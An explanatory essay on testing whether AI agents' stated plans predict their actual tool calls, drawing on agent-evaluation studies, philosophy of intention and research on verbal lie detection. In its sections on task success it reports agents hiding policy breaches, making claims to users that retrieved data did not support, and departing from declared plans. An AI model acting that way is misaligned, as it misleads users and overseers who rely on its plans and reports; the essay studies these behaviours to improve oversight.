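# Scoring AI plan descriptions by their checkable predictions about intermediate steps

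## Agents, plan descriptions and execution traces

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Many agents can write a plan before they start. Scoring such a plan by its checkable predictions is a proposed way to test whether it describes what the agent will do or only sounds like a sensible plan for that kind of task.

People already act on these plans. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent reads files, explores with shell commands and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Google added a similar read-only mode to its own command-line agent in March 2026 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). If a user approves a generic plan description and then stops watching the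 agent, the approval covers less of what the agent will do than the user thinks.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that models accurately describe the procedures they follow. In one small, clear case, researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when they traced the computation inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

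Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for the same gap in behaviour. They had models predict how they would act across nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a right answer under pushback or break a policy while using tools. When the models saw only a bare description of the situation, their predictions correlated with measured behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, and they did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

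That leaves the question open for plans, because the models predicted rates of behaviour, and on the tool-using evaluations they saw only the opening state of a long interaction. The steps of one concrete task may be easier to foresee. But even a generic plan can be accurate, because if an agent takes the usual steps, its run will match any description of those steps, whoever wrote it. So agreement between plan and run is not by itself evidence that the plan is specific to this agent and task.

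### What an agent leaves behind

The smallest unit is the tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments the model passes to it, such as a file-reading tool with the path `parser.py`. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the loop that produces these calls. The model receives general instructions and the task. It responds with tool calls, the tools run, and the model then either calls more tools or writes a final answer. The software that runs this loop is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Predictions about an agent's steps also apply to the two together, since a model with different tools will take different steps.

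An execution trace is the ordered record of the tool calls, their arguments and their results in one run. Yagubyan writes the calls as a sequence τ = (c₁, …, cₖ), where each call cᵢ = (nameᵢ, aᵢ) pairs a tool's name with its arguments, and the run ends with a text response. Checking a plan also requires the results, because a call can be attempted and fail. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which scores how far into a run an agent's actions remain feasible, counts an action as executable only if the tool is available, the arguments fit the tool's format, the preconditions hold at that moment, and any earlier values it refers to exist. Without the results, a reader can't tell whether a call failed on one of these conditions.

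An agent's own account of its run is weaker evidence. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but the only way to know is to check the database for the reservation. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which presents a framework for comparing an agent's goals, plans and actions, includes a grading prompt that covers a less obvious case, in which code prepares the text for a tool call but never makes the call.

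A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task (Anthropic uses the word "trial"). An agent can act differently each time it runs the same task, so a plan that fits one rollout may not fit the next. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so that all the variation came from the models. Average agreement between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, where 1 means identical. The models were from the older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generation, and newer ones may be more consistent. An agent's next tool seems easier to predict than the arguments it will pass to that tool, and the interesting predictions in a plan (which file, which search term) are mostly about arguments.

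A plan description is the agent's account, given before the run, of how it will carry out the task. A prompt can require a detailed one. The prompt in *PIVOT* (2026), a method for refining what agents plan and do, forbids any tool use until the agent has written a plan that gives the intended tool and a successful result for each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, by contrast, the agent has already read files by the time it writes the plan. This probably improves the plan but also weakens the test, since "It will open `parser.py`" is hardly a prediction once the agent has had the file open. Whether the agent then keeps its plan in view while it works is a separate choice, and it affects how to interpret a match between the plan and the execution trace.

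### Why success cannot answer the question

Agents are usually judged by whether they finish the task. This doesn't measure the accuracy of their plan descriptions, because an agent can succeed or fail whether or not it described its plan accurately.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of violations that outcome scores miss, includes an example from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent was supposed to use a calculator tool for arithmetic. In eleven instances it skipped the tool and did the arithmetic in its message, as in "$248 + $259 = $507". The sum is right, and the final state of the database can be right too, but a plan description that included a calculator call would have been false.

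Agents often violate procedure on tasks they are reported to have completed successfully. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on the earlier τ-bench and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as a breach of company policy or a claim to the user that the retrieved data did not support. GPT-5 did much of the judging and was also one of the three models tested, so the exact shares deserve some caution. These are also violations of the company's rules, whereas a plan test would look for departures from the agent's own account of its plan. Still, the results show that a correct end state can hide faults in the intermediate steps.

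A further worry in programming is that an agent may remember a repair instead of working it out, and a passing test suite does not distinguish the two. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing real software issues, under eight settings for the plan in its instructions. The standard plan told the agent to navigate to the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. When they removed the plan, the four models solved fewer issues overall, but each also solved some that it had failed with the plan. Much of that was run-to-run variation. In the cases they inspected by hand, the model following the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and got stuck on it, while without the plan it skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. Liu and colleagues call this alarming, because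 the model may have seen the solution in training.

Failing a task also doesn't show that an agent departed from its plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that an agent can follow its plan faithfully and fail because the plan did not suit the task. GPT-5 mini, one of the four models that Liu and colleagues studied, even kept somewhat closer to the standard plan on the issues it failed to solve than on those it solved. The difference was well within chance, but a plausible explanation is that the model skips steps when a problem is easy.

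By contrast, Anthropic advises people who build evaluations to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. This seems right for measuring competence, but it applies less when the evaluation tests whether the agent correctly named its own steps. It is still a reason to avoid pedantic grading. An agent that swaps one search tool for another has departed from its plan less than an agent that never searches, and the prompt in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* accordingly separates substitution and omission as different faults.

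### The test in five steps

The proposed test sets the plan against the trace.

1. Elicit the plan. The agent receives the task and the list of its tools, and describes how it will proceed before it makes any call.
2. Fix the commitments. A commitment is a statement taken from the plan that a trace can show to be true or false. A person or another model extracts the list and freezes it before the run, so that nobody can reread the plan in the light of what happened.
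3. Run the agent, preferably several times, and keep every trace.
4. Grade the trace. A commitment that the trace bears out is a hit, and one that it does not is a miss.
5. Compare the result with a null model, which is a rule for predicting steps without using the plan. Whatever the plan earns beyond the null model is its skill.

No published study seems to have combined all five, though each part exists. The nearest precedent for asking agents for predictions and then comparing them with what happened concerns token use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents estimate how many tokens they would use on a task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the unit in which providers charge). The estimates correlated with real use at 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low. Token use is hard to predict partly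 because it varies between runs. For a given agent, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. But a token count is a single number, and an agent could predict it correctly while being wrong about every file and test along the way.

Oota and colleagues come closer to checking individual steps. In one of their conditions, three models wrote plans, a general-purpose agent loop received each plan as context, and fixed rules checked whether the run carried out every declared step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The share of runs that passed ranged from 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repair, to 68%, for DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks. This share fell steeply as plans got longer. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps and about 5% of those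 with six or seven.

This standard is strict, because one miss in seven counts the same as seven misses. The figures also don't show how many runs would have matched a plan that anybody could have written for the task. That number may well be high in software repair, where agents tend to follow a routine. Most of the Devstral-small runs that Liu and colleagues collected with no plan in the instructions still went through navigating, reproducing, patching and validating in the standard order, with some other actions mixed in. The null model is meant to keep a plan from being given credit for predicting this routine.

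### The date-parsing example

In an invented example, an agent has to fix a program that misreads dates containing French month names. The bug causes one test in the program's repository to fail. The relevant files are `parser.py`, which contains the code that reads dates, and `locale_table.json`, which lists the month names in each language.

Before it starts, the agent writes that it will search the repository for the date code, look at `parser.py`, and run the failing test to see the error. It expects to fix the bug in the locale table. It also writes that it will leave the test files unchanged and finish by running the full test suite.

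This plan contains six commitments. Each has a base rate, which is how often the step occurs in comparable runs, regardless of what is in the plan. Earlier repairs of similar bugs in the same repository would be a natural source for these rates, but the ones here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Commitment | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Opens `parser.py` | 0.95 |
| C2 | Searches the repository before the first edit | 0.90 |
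| C3 | Runs the failing test before the first edit | 0.60 |
| C4 | Makes the repair in `locale_table.json` | 0.05 |
| C5 | Leaves test files alone | 0.90 |
| C6 | Runs the full test suite after the last edit | 0.80 |

Commitments C1 and C4 name files, so they are claims about call arguments. C2, C3 and C6 depend on order, so a grader needs the whole sequence of calls to check them. C5 predicts that no test file will be edited, so a single such edit falsifies it, and a grader can confirm it only at the end of the run.

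Most of the list is what nearly any competent repair looks like. C3 is less of a safe bet, which is at least realistic, given that three of the four models in the work of Liu and colleagues tended to skip reproducing the bug even with instructions to do it. C4 is the odd one out. The repair lands in the locale table in only one comparable run in twenty, so an agent that names the file in advance and then edits it has foreseen something that the usual routine would not supply. (A careful reader of the task might have guessed it too, from the words "French month names".)

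Suppose the agent now does everything it announced, except that it makes the repair in `parser.py`, and all the tests pass. The user has a working program, and the plan has five hits out of six. That score overstates the plan's accuracy, because the same six statements would get 4.2 hits on average from routine alone, and the one miss is the only statement specific to this bug.

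## A plan as forecast, intention or instruction

The agent in the date-parsing example writes that it will run the failing test before it edits anything. That sentence could be a forecast of what the trace will show. It could also report an intention, if the agent has decided to run the test. And if the sentence stays in the agent's context, it can work as an instruction, because the model reads it again before choosing each tool call.

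The number of correct predictions doesn't show whether a plan served as a forecast, an intention or an instruction. An agent that accurately predicts its own usual behavior and an agent that follows any plan in its context can both get six out of six predictions right.

### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) used "prediction" broadly enough to cover estimates of the future, expressions of intention and orders. These differ partly in where the mistake lies when the prediction turns out false. Her example is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the shopper's list includes butter and he comes home without any, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" won't fix it. If the detective's list includes butter that was never in the basket, the detective has to change the list. The shopper's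 mistake is the same whether he wrote his list himself or his wife wrote it as an order.

Whether a missed commitment is an error in the run or in the plan depends on what the reader wanted the plan for. A user who approved the plan can reasonably complain that the agent didn't do what it said. But someone testing whether the agent can describe its own procedure has to treat the plan like the detective's list, even though the agent wrote it in advance, and count the miss against the plan. The agent may still have been right to skip the test.

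Anscombe's rule has an exception that matters for coding agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a mistake is one of performance only if it did not come from a false belief about the means or about what was possible. Suppose the agent planned to fix the locale table, opened it, and found that the French month names were all correct. Its plan rested on a false belief about the repository, so this miss is a mistake of judgement. If it saw wrong names in the table and patched `parser.py` anyway, that is closer to a mistake of performance, like forgetting the butter. Agents often depart from their declared plans, as Oota and colleagues found, and a bare count of misses mixes the two kinds of error. Evaluators can often use the trace to distinguish them, because it shows whether the agent opened the table and what was in it.

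Anscombe also offered a way to recognise an intention without waiting for the outcome. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If an agent says "I will run the test first", the answer "Because the error message will show where the parsing fails" gives a reason for acting, while "Because I ran the test first in most earlier repairs" gives evidence that it will. Asking "Why?" is not much help with a language model, which can produce either kind of answer on request. It is more informative to vary whether the agent can read the plan while it works and see what changes.

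### Does intending imply believing?

If everyone who intends to do something also believes that they will do it, then every sincere plan contains a forecast, and it is fair to score the plan as one. Ordinary speech gives the premise some support. People express intentions by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief, and the philosopher Paul Grice noted that "I intend to do it, but I might not do it" sounds odd.

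David Velleman took the idea further in his early view, which holds that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that a person forms out of a desire for its fulfilment, and that represents itself as such. Someone who decides to have soup for lunch expects to have it because they want this to come true, and the expectation helps to bring it about. The desire requirement excludes cases like the insomniac in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, whose belief that he won't fall asleep may keep him awake even though he doesn't intend to lie awake. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, also identify intentions with beliefs, specifically those a person holds on the basis of practical reasoning. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, accepts that intending always comes with a belief but denies that the intention is even partly that belief.

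Velleman's account relies on a general tendency to act as one expects to act. Michael Bratman objected that this tendency should also push people to fulfil expectations that are not intentions, such as the expectation of tripping over a step. This sounds absurd for people, but it could be true of language models, because a model might conform to the sentence "you will probably skip the test" about as readily as to its own plan to run the test.

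Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes, without knowing whether he is succeeding. If all ten copies come out, he has made them intentionally, even though he didn't believe he was making them. In a similar case from Bratman, about the future, a forgetful person intends to mail some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will remember.

One reply is that these people only intend to try. But then a man who tries and fails has done everything he intended, which seems wrong, and the forgetful man may not even believe that he will try. Another reply is that the copier knows he is making ten copies, in the sense that he is engaged in doing so, however the copies turn out. This works less well for the forgetful man, who hasn't started on the bills. The most plausible reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kieran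 Setiya, is that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident that they will act than they would otherwise be. This claim is weak enough to be consistent with both examples.

An agent's stated plan therefore supports a forecast of some strength, and the person running the test has to ask how strong. Grice thought that people predict their own actions by combining what they intend with what they know about their abilities. An agent might have a definite intention and a poor estimate of its abilities, so it makes sense to ask for the forecast separately. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which tests introspection in language models, contains a prompt of roughly this kind. The model has to predict the probabilities that its "future self" will give after reasoning through an ethical dilemma. A request for a plan could likewise end with the question "What will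 the record of your tool calls show?"

### Plans that are partial and open to revision

Bratman treats intentions mainly as elements of plans. They settle what a person will do, resist reconsideration, and let other people rely on the person to do it. They are also typically partial, and the person fills in the means as circumstances become clearer.

A plan that doesn't name a file is therefore incomplete but not wrong about the file, so the omission shouldn't count as a miss or earn credit. An agent that changes its plan because of something it learned has behaved sensibly by Bratman's standards, but its forecast still failed.

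How much of a task a plan covers can depend on the agent's instructions. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two strategies for agents that can't see their whole environment. Conservative agents rely only on stated or observed facts, so they usually plan as far as an intermediate subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extend the plan when they get there. Aggressive agents fill in missing facts with assumptions, plan to the goal, and replan when the environment rejects an action. An aggressive plan gives a grader more commitments to check, but more of them depend on guesses, so a conservative agent could have a higher hit rate simply because it predicted less.

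### Three arms

The proposed experiment scores plans under three conditions, or arms.

- **Kept.** The plan stays in the agent's context while it works.
- **Withheld.** A copy of the agent, with the same model, tools, instructions and task, writes the plan in a separate session. The agent that does the task never sees it.
- **Inserted.** The agent's context contains a plan that another person or model wrote, in the place where its own plan would be.

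The withheld arm tests the plan as a forecast, because the agent never reads the plan and so cannot be following it. In the kept arm, the plan is both a forecast and a possible instruction. This arm is closest to ordinary use, where a user approves a plan and the agent then works with it in view. The inserted arm measures how far the agent follows a plan just because it is there, as the shopper follows his wife's list.

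For a commitment *c*, let *p*ₖ(*c*) be the share of kept runs in which *c* comes true, and *p*ᵥᵥ(*c*) the share of withheld runs. The estimated effect of stating the plan is

Δ(*c*) = *p*ₖ(*c*) − *p*ᵥᵥ(*c*).

Both arms must use the same plan. The copy writes it once, the researcher freezes the commitments, and runs are randomly assigned to have the exchange pasted into their context or not. Both arms then have the same model, task and statements under test, and the systematic difference is whether the agent can read the plan. An agent that can't read it may still make its own plan as it works, so Δ compares having this plan in view with whatever the agent does by default.

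The following invented figures continue the date-parsing example, with 20 runs in each arm. Under the inserted plan, the agent should edit `parser.py` straight away and run tests only afterwards.

| | Runs the failing test before the first edit (C3) | Makes the repair in `locale_table.json` (C4) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in comparable repairs | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Withheld | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Kept | 0.95 | 0.60 |
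| Inserted | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the kept arm both commitments beat their base rates by a wide margin, but for different reasons. The margin splits into two parts:

*p*ₖ − base rate = (*p*ᵥᵥ − base rate) + (*p*ₖ − *p*ᵥᵥ).

For C3 this gives 0.35 = 0 + 0.35. Without the plan in view, the agent runs the test no more often than in comparable repairs, so the whole gain comes from having the statement in its context. For C4 it gives 0.55 = 0.50 + 0.05, so nearly all of the gain is foresight. With 20 runs per arm, the standard error of Δ is about 0.12 for C3 and 0.16 for C4, so the 0.05 could easily be zero.

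The inserted arm shows that this invented agent would also have followed somebody else's plan, so its good record on C3 in the kept arm is poor evidence of self-knowledge. This result doesn't undermine C4, because the agent usually repaired the locale table even when it had no plan to follow.

### What related experiments suggest

Researchers have often given agents plans to follow, as Liu and colleagues did with their standard plan for software repair. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) contains the published experiment most similar to the three arms. The researchers chose moments in customer-service and application tasks when an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first, A or B. They compared a plan that put A first, an otherwise matching plan that put B first, and no plan. In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 91% of runs with the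 A plan, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% with the B plan.

Removing the A plan therefore changed the agent's choice by only 6 percentage points, while switching to the B plan changed it by 91. Inferring from the 6 points that the agent hardly responds to plans is the "default trap". The agent would have chosen A in most runs without the plan, so the plan could raise that share by at most 15 points. A small Δ can mislead in the same way, which is a good reason to include the inserted arm. A model wrote the plans in pairs for this experiment, so the results concern how plans steer agents and don't show whether agents can foresee their own steps.

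Li and colleagues also found that the default depended heavily on the order of the records in a customer's account. When they reversed that order, the share of runs without a plan that chose A fell by 63 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The withheld agent therefore has to see the task laid out exactly as the copy saw it, or the experiment will also measure the effect of the layout.

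Keeping a plan in context also makes the context longer and moves everything after it. Mehta and Datta (2026) faced this problem in *Plans Fade Fast*, where they replayed identical actions with and without the exchange containing the plan and compared the model's internal states. In Llama-3.1-70B on simulated household tasks, the difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. This might mean that a plan mostly influences the next step or so, but the replayed replies could bring the plan's wording back into the version without the plan, and in exploratory runs with Qwen3 the difference grew over time. The three-arm design avoids this leak because each withheld agent writes its own replies. It would still benefit from two controls that Mehta and Datta recommend, filler text of the same length and a shuffled version of the plan.

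Where a researcher inserts a plan probably matters as well. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small Qwen models a file-moving task in which some files were locked and the locks changed along the way. When they inserted reasoning written for a history that differed in the state of one lock, the agent acted on that reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. An inserted plan should therefore appear where the agent's own plan would, in the same first-person style, so that the comparison doesn't change the plan's placement as well as its author.

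Mouseli and Moayedi also found that old notes can mislead an agent. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 10 cases without the note and in 31 with it. Stating a plan could do similar damage by holding an agent to a step that no longer makes sense, in which case a large Δ would make the plan more accurate but the work worse.

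### Does a withheld plan still belong to the agent?

An obvious objection to the withheld arm is that a copy of the agent made the plan, not the agent itself. If the agent does something else, it hasn't broken any commitment of its own. A shopper who loses his list, by contrast, still made it and may remember most of it.

The objection is correct about intention, which is why misses in the withheld arm shouldn't count as broken promises. But it assumes that an agent which has made a plan keeps something besides the text, and this is doubtful for ordinary chat models. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models host the word-guessing game, in which the host must choose a secret word and stick to it. A model may choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. If two words both fit the visible conversation,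 a model that sees only the conversation has to respond in the same way whichever word it "chose", even when the rules require different answers. Baldelli and colleagues tested this by splitting a game into branches, asking for the secret word in one and proposing other possible words in the rest. Standard chat models of all sizes failed to stay consistent.

When the plan and the private reasoning behind it are both gone, the agent may have no commitment left to honour. This is also a reason to paste the copy's plan into the kept runs. A model that finds a plan in its own earlier reply is in the same position as one that has just written it, provided the harness treats the private reasoning the same way in both cases.

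In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen coding model against three criteria drawn partly from Bratman's work: a goal should form before the action, allow different means, and last while the action goes on. The researchers could detect the model's next sub-goal a few tokens before the model began the corresponding code, and could still detect it while the model wrote that code. But the model seemed to keep recomputing the sub-goal from the task description instead of carrying it forward. When the researchers changed what certain components of the model read in that description, the model switched to the substituted sub-goal about 94% of the time.

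If agents generally work like this, a copy and an acting agent that read the same task will often arrive at the same steps, and the withheld arm fairly tests whether the copy can predict those steps. But the prompts in this experiment listed the sub-tasks. In an open-ended task, the agent has to come up with its own steps, and it may reread a plan in its context as it does so.

The objection still partly applies to arbitrary choices. If the agent could equally well open either of two files first, the copy may name one and the acting agent may open the other, and neither has made a mistake. A researcher can look for such choices by asking several copies for a plan. If the copies disagree about a step, a wrong prediction about it is weak evidence that the agent lacks self-knowledge.

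## Checkable details in human lie detection

Research on police interviews offers a precedent for judging an account by its checkable details. In 2014 the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher published the first tests of their verifiability approach, which looks for signs of lying in how many checkable details a person offers. They did not design it for language models, and a plan description differs from an alibi, but more than a decade of experiments have now tested the approach. Some of the results are disappointing, especially when people describe what they plan to do rather than what they have done.

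### The liar's dilemma

People take a detailed story as a sign of honesty, so a liar wants to supply plenty of detail, but an investigator may check any false detail and expose the lie. Nahari and Nisin (2019), in *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars*, call this the liars' dilemma. Liars can escape it by giving vivid details that nobody can verify. In an example from *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen at the time of a burglary is hard to refute, whereas one who says she was on the number 25 bus has given the police something to check.

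The approach predicts that truth tellers will give more checkable details than liars. To test this, coders first mark the details in a statement about what the person saw, heard or did, and about where, when and in what order things happened. Then they decide which of these an investigator could verify, because an identifiable person took part or was watching, or because the activity left a record such as a card payment or camera footage. In one practice statement, a student described ordering a tempeh sandwich in the campus cafeteria. The order counts as checkable because an investigator could find the person behind the counter. The student's remark that he felt overwhelmed by the choice doesn't count as a detail.

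The coders count the details that somebody could check in principle, but they don't check them. They treat a higher number of these details, or a higher proportion of them among all the details, as a sign of honesty.

In the first study, *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) had 38 people write a true or false account of what they had done in a recent half hour. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth-tellers and about as many uncheckable ones. Classifying participants by their number of checkable details was correct for 79% of them, compared with 63% when using the total number of details. This suggests an advantage for checkability, but the difference amounts to six of the 38 participants.

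### Warning people about the check

Lie detection methods tend to fail once suspects know how they work, but the verifiability approach may work better. *The verifiability approach* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) reports a second experiment, which collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who were innocent. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that someone would check whether their statements were verifiable, a warning called the information protocol. The warning led truth tellers to add checkable details but had no such effect on liars, so the two groups became easier to tell apart.

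A plausible explanation is that honest people know more checkable details than they first mention, and will add them once they know that such details matter. Liars would have to invent these details and risk being caught.

A recent experiment shows the pattern unusually clearly. In *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026) asked 410 people to write to their doctor for a sick-leave certificate. Half had really had COVID-19 and half made the illness up. The averages were as follows.

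| | All details | Checkable details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, warned | 25.3 | 11.0 |
| Honest, not warned | 19.0 | 4.7 |
| Feigning, warned | 14.9 | 2.3 |
| Feigning, not warned | 9.1 | 2.4 |

The feigners who received the warning wrote about six more details than those who did not, but none of the increase was in checkable details. Without the warning, the share of checkable details was 0.27 for honest reports and 0.28 for invented ones, so it was useless as a sign of honesty.

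Other experiments on feigned illness have had different results. In work by Boskovic and colleagues that Ribatti and colleagues cite, warned feigners fabricated checkable details and wrote more than the people with genuine symptoms. That makes sense if the feigners doubted that anyone would follow up, because inventing an appointment is risky only if someone calls the clinic. Ribatti and colleagues didn't verify any details either, so their results show how checkable the reports looked, not how many of the details were true.

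### How large is the difference?

Two 2021 meta-analyses pooled the experiments done by then. They report the difference between truth tellers and liars as an effect size, *d* or *g*, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (*g* includes a slight correction for small samples).

In *The Verifiability Approach*, Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021) found *g* = 0.42 for the number of checkable details, across 20 comparisons with 1,532 people, and *g* = 0.49 for checkable details as a share of all details. The other meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), found *d* = 0.49 for both measures, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. The two probably drew on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Vrij and Nahari also co-wrote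 the first meta-analysis.

Neither meta-analysis found that liars reliably give more uncheckable details than truth tellers. The evidence that liars pad their stories with such details is therefore weaker than the evidence that they leave out checkable ones.

Palena and colleagues found that the size of the effect depended on whether the interviewer used the information protocol and whether the statement was about an event. In *The Lies we Live*, the approach could not distinguish the truth from lies about one's job, which involve no single event to describe. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* reports a much larger effect for suspects' alibis and a smaller one where participants had an incentive to appear credible. The smaller effect is a concern for practical use, because real suspects have a very strong incentive to appear credible. Both papers recommend more replications,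 and Palena and colleagues also recommend field studies.

One independent replication already existed by then. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) noted in *The verifiability approach to deception detection* that at least one of the three original authors had co-written each of the 13 published reports in a recent review. They preregistered their methods and predictions and repeated the warned half of the second 2014 experiment. Thirty-four students in Amsterdam stole a statistics exam from a mailbox and copied it, while 38 others went about their normal business on campus. After hearing that an interviewer would check whether their details were verifiable, everyone wrote a statement claiming to have done only ordinary things.

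The main prediction held, with truth tellers giving 7.2 checkable details on average and liars 3.8. But the effect (*d* = 0.50) was less than half the original 1.14, and its confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.98. The share of checkable details, which is supposed to work as an index for individual cases, did not differ significantly between the groups.

An effect of 0.49 can sound respectable until one translates it into people. If the counts in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the proportion of the two distributions that overlaps is

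2Φ(−*d*/2) = 2Φ(−0.245) ≈ 0.81,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So about 81% of the two distributions coincide. A randomly chosen truth teller has a 64% chance of giving more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar. And if half of the suspects are lying, the best possible cut-off on the count sorts about 60% of them correctly, when tossing a coin would sort 50%. Real counts are more lopsided than this (one truth teller in Amsterdam gave 43 checkable details), so these figures are approximate. They still make it hard to see how the count alone could decide an individual case.

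Verschuere and colleagues also found that the total number of details, checkable or not, separated the groups better (*d* = 0.80) than the number of checkable ones. They found the same in the original data (1.56 against 1.14). This finding is the reverse of the result in the first study with 38 people. If it holds up, judging whether each detail is checkable would add nothing to a simple count of details.

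The results may be weak because only 46% of the Amsterdam participants thought the interviewer was likely to check their details. The effect was somewhat larger among those who did (*d* = 0.64), but that group had only 33 people, too few to draw much from the difference.

### Lies about what one is going to do

A plan is about the future, so research on false intentions is a closer comparison than research on alibis. A typical false intention is a cover story, in which someone intends to do one thing but claims to be about to do another.

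True intentions should plausibly sound different from false ones, because people who really mean to do something tend to imagine doing it in advance, drawing on memories of similar occasions. Someone with a cover story has no plan to carry it out, so they should picture it in less detail. However, liars can rehearse answers to the questions they expect, which usually include what they are going to do. They are less likely to prepare for questions about how they made the plan.

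*True and false intentions* (Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 70 students in Gothenburg. Half planned to buy two gifts in a large shopping mall. The other half planned to leave a memory stick with illegal material on a shelf in the same mall, and prepared a cover story about shopping. Each had ten minutes to prepare, with maps and internet access. The researchers stopped all the students before they could leave and interviewed them, first about their intentions and then about their planning.

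When asked what they intended to do, liars and truth tellers gave answers of similar length and detail. But when asked how they had planned it, truth tellers used 116 words on average and liars used 65, and coders rated the truth tellers' answers as more detailed. Both groups found the planning questions less expected than the other questions. Liars did not find them harder than truth tellers did, perhaps because they settled for shorter answers.

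In an unplanned result, coders rated truth tellers' answers as clearer than liars', in a sense close to "more specific", even on the expected question about intentions. Sooniste and colleagues speculate that a liar might say "fruit" where a truth teller would say "bananas".

Later results were less encouraging. In *Spatial and Temporal Details in Intentions*, Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2013) found that people with a true intention gave more details of place and time than liars in a 26-question interview, but not in a second experiment that used a single question. In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) closely repeated the procedure with ferry passengers and found that truth tellers gave no more specific times than liars. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference, although the sample was a little small.

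In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) sent students to a university computer room with a USB stick. Some were supposed to install a virus, under the cover story that they were installing SlideDog, a presentation program. The others really intended to install SlideDog and use it for a presentation. Just before the students plugged in the stick, someone posing as an IT employee took them aside and asked five questions about what they meant to do and five about how they had planned the presentation.

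The students found the planning questions less expected and harder to answer, but coders saw no reliable difference between liars and truth tellers in plausibility or amount of detail. If anything, the liars gave more detail, averaging 7.1 details on the planning questions compared with 5.2 for the truth tellers. An automated word count also found significantly more references to time in the liars' answers. Bogaard and colleagues suspect that some students didn't know the topic well and so had little to draw on even when they were honest. They also note that people generally give fewer details about intentions than about past events, which leaves liars less to imitate.

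Earlier experiments also failed to show a consistent difference in detail between liars and truth tellers. Bogaard and colleagues list 13, of which 12 compared the amount of detail. Six of those found no difference. Four found that liars gave less detail in at least one part or condition of the interview, and three found that they gave more (one experiment found both, depending on the question). The verifiability approach itself has had at least one success with future plans. According to PsyPost, when 399 airport travellers told the truth or lied about their plans, the truth tellers gave a higher proportion of checkable details. But the effect was small, and Verschuere and colleagues put it at 0.28.

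Asking people to be specific has not helped much either. Kleinberg, Nahari and colleagues (2017), in *An investigation on the detectability of deceptive intent about flying*, asked 222 people about real or invented travel plans. They told some to give as much information as possible and others to be as specific as possible about times and places. The second instruction made both liars and truth tellers more specific but did not help tell them apart.

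All of these experiments compare honest people with liars. For an agent's plan, it is at least as relevant whether people go on to do what they described. *Temporal distance and veracity effects on the level of detail in statements* (Warmelink and O'Connell, 2023) also examined this, and found that intentions people later completed were no more detailed than those they did not complete.

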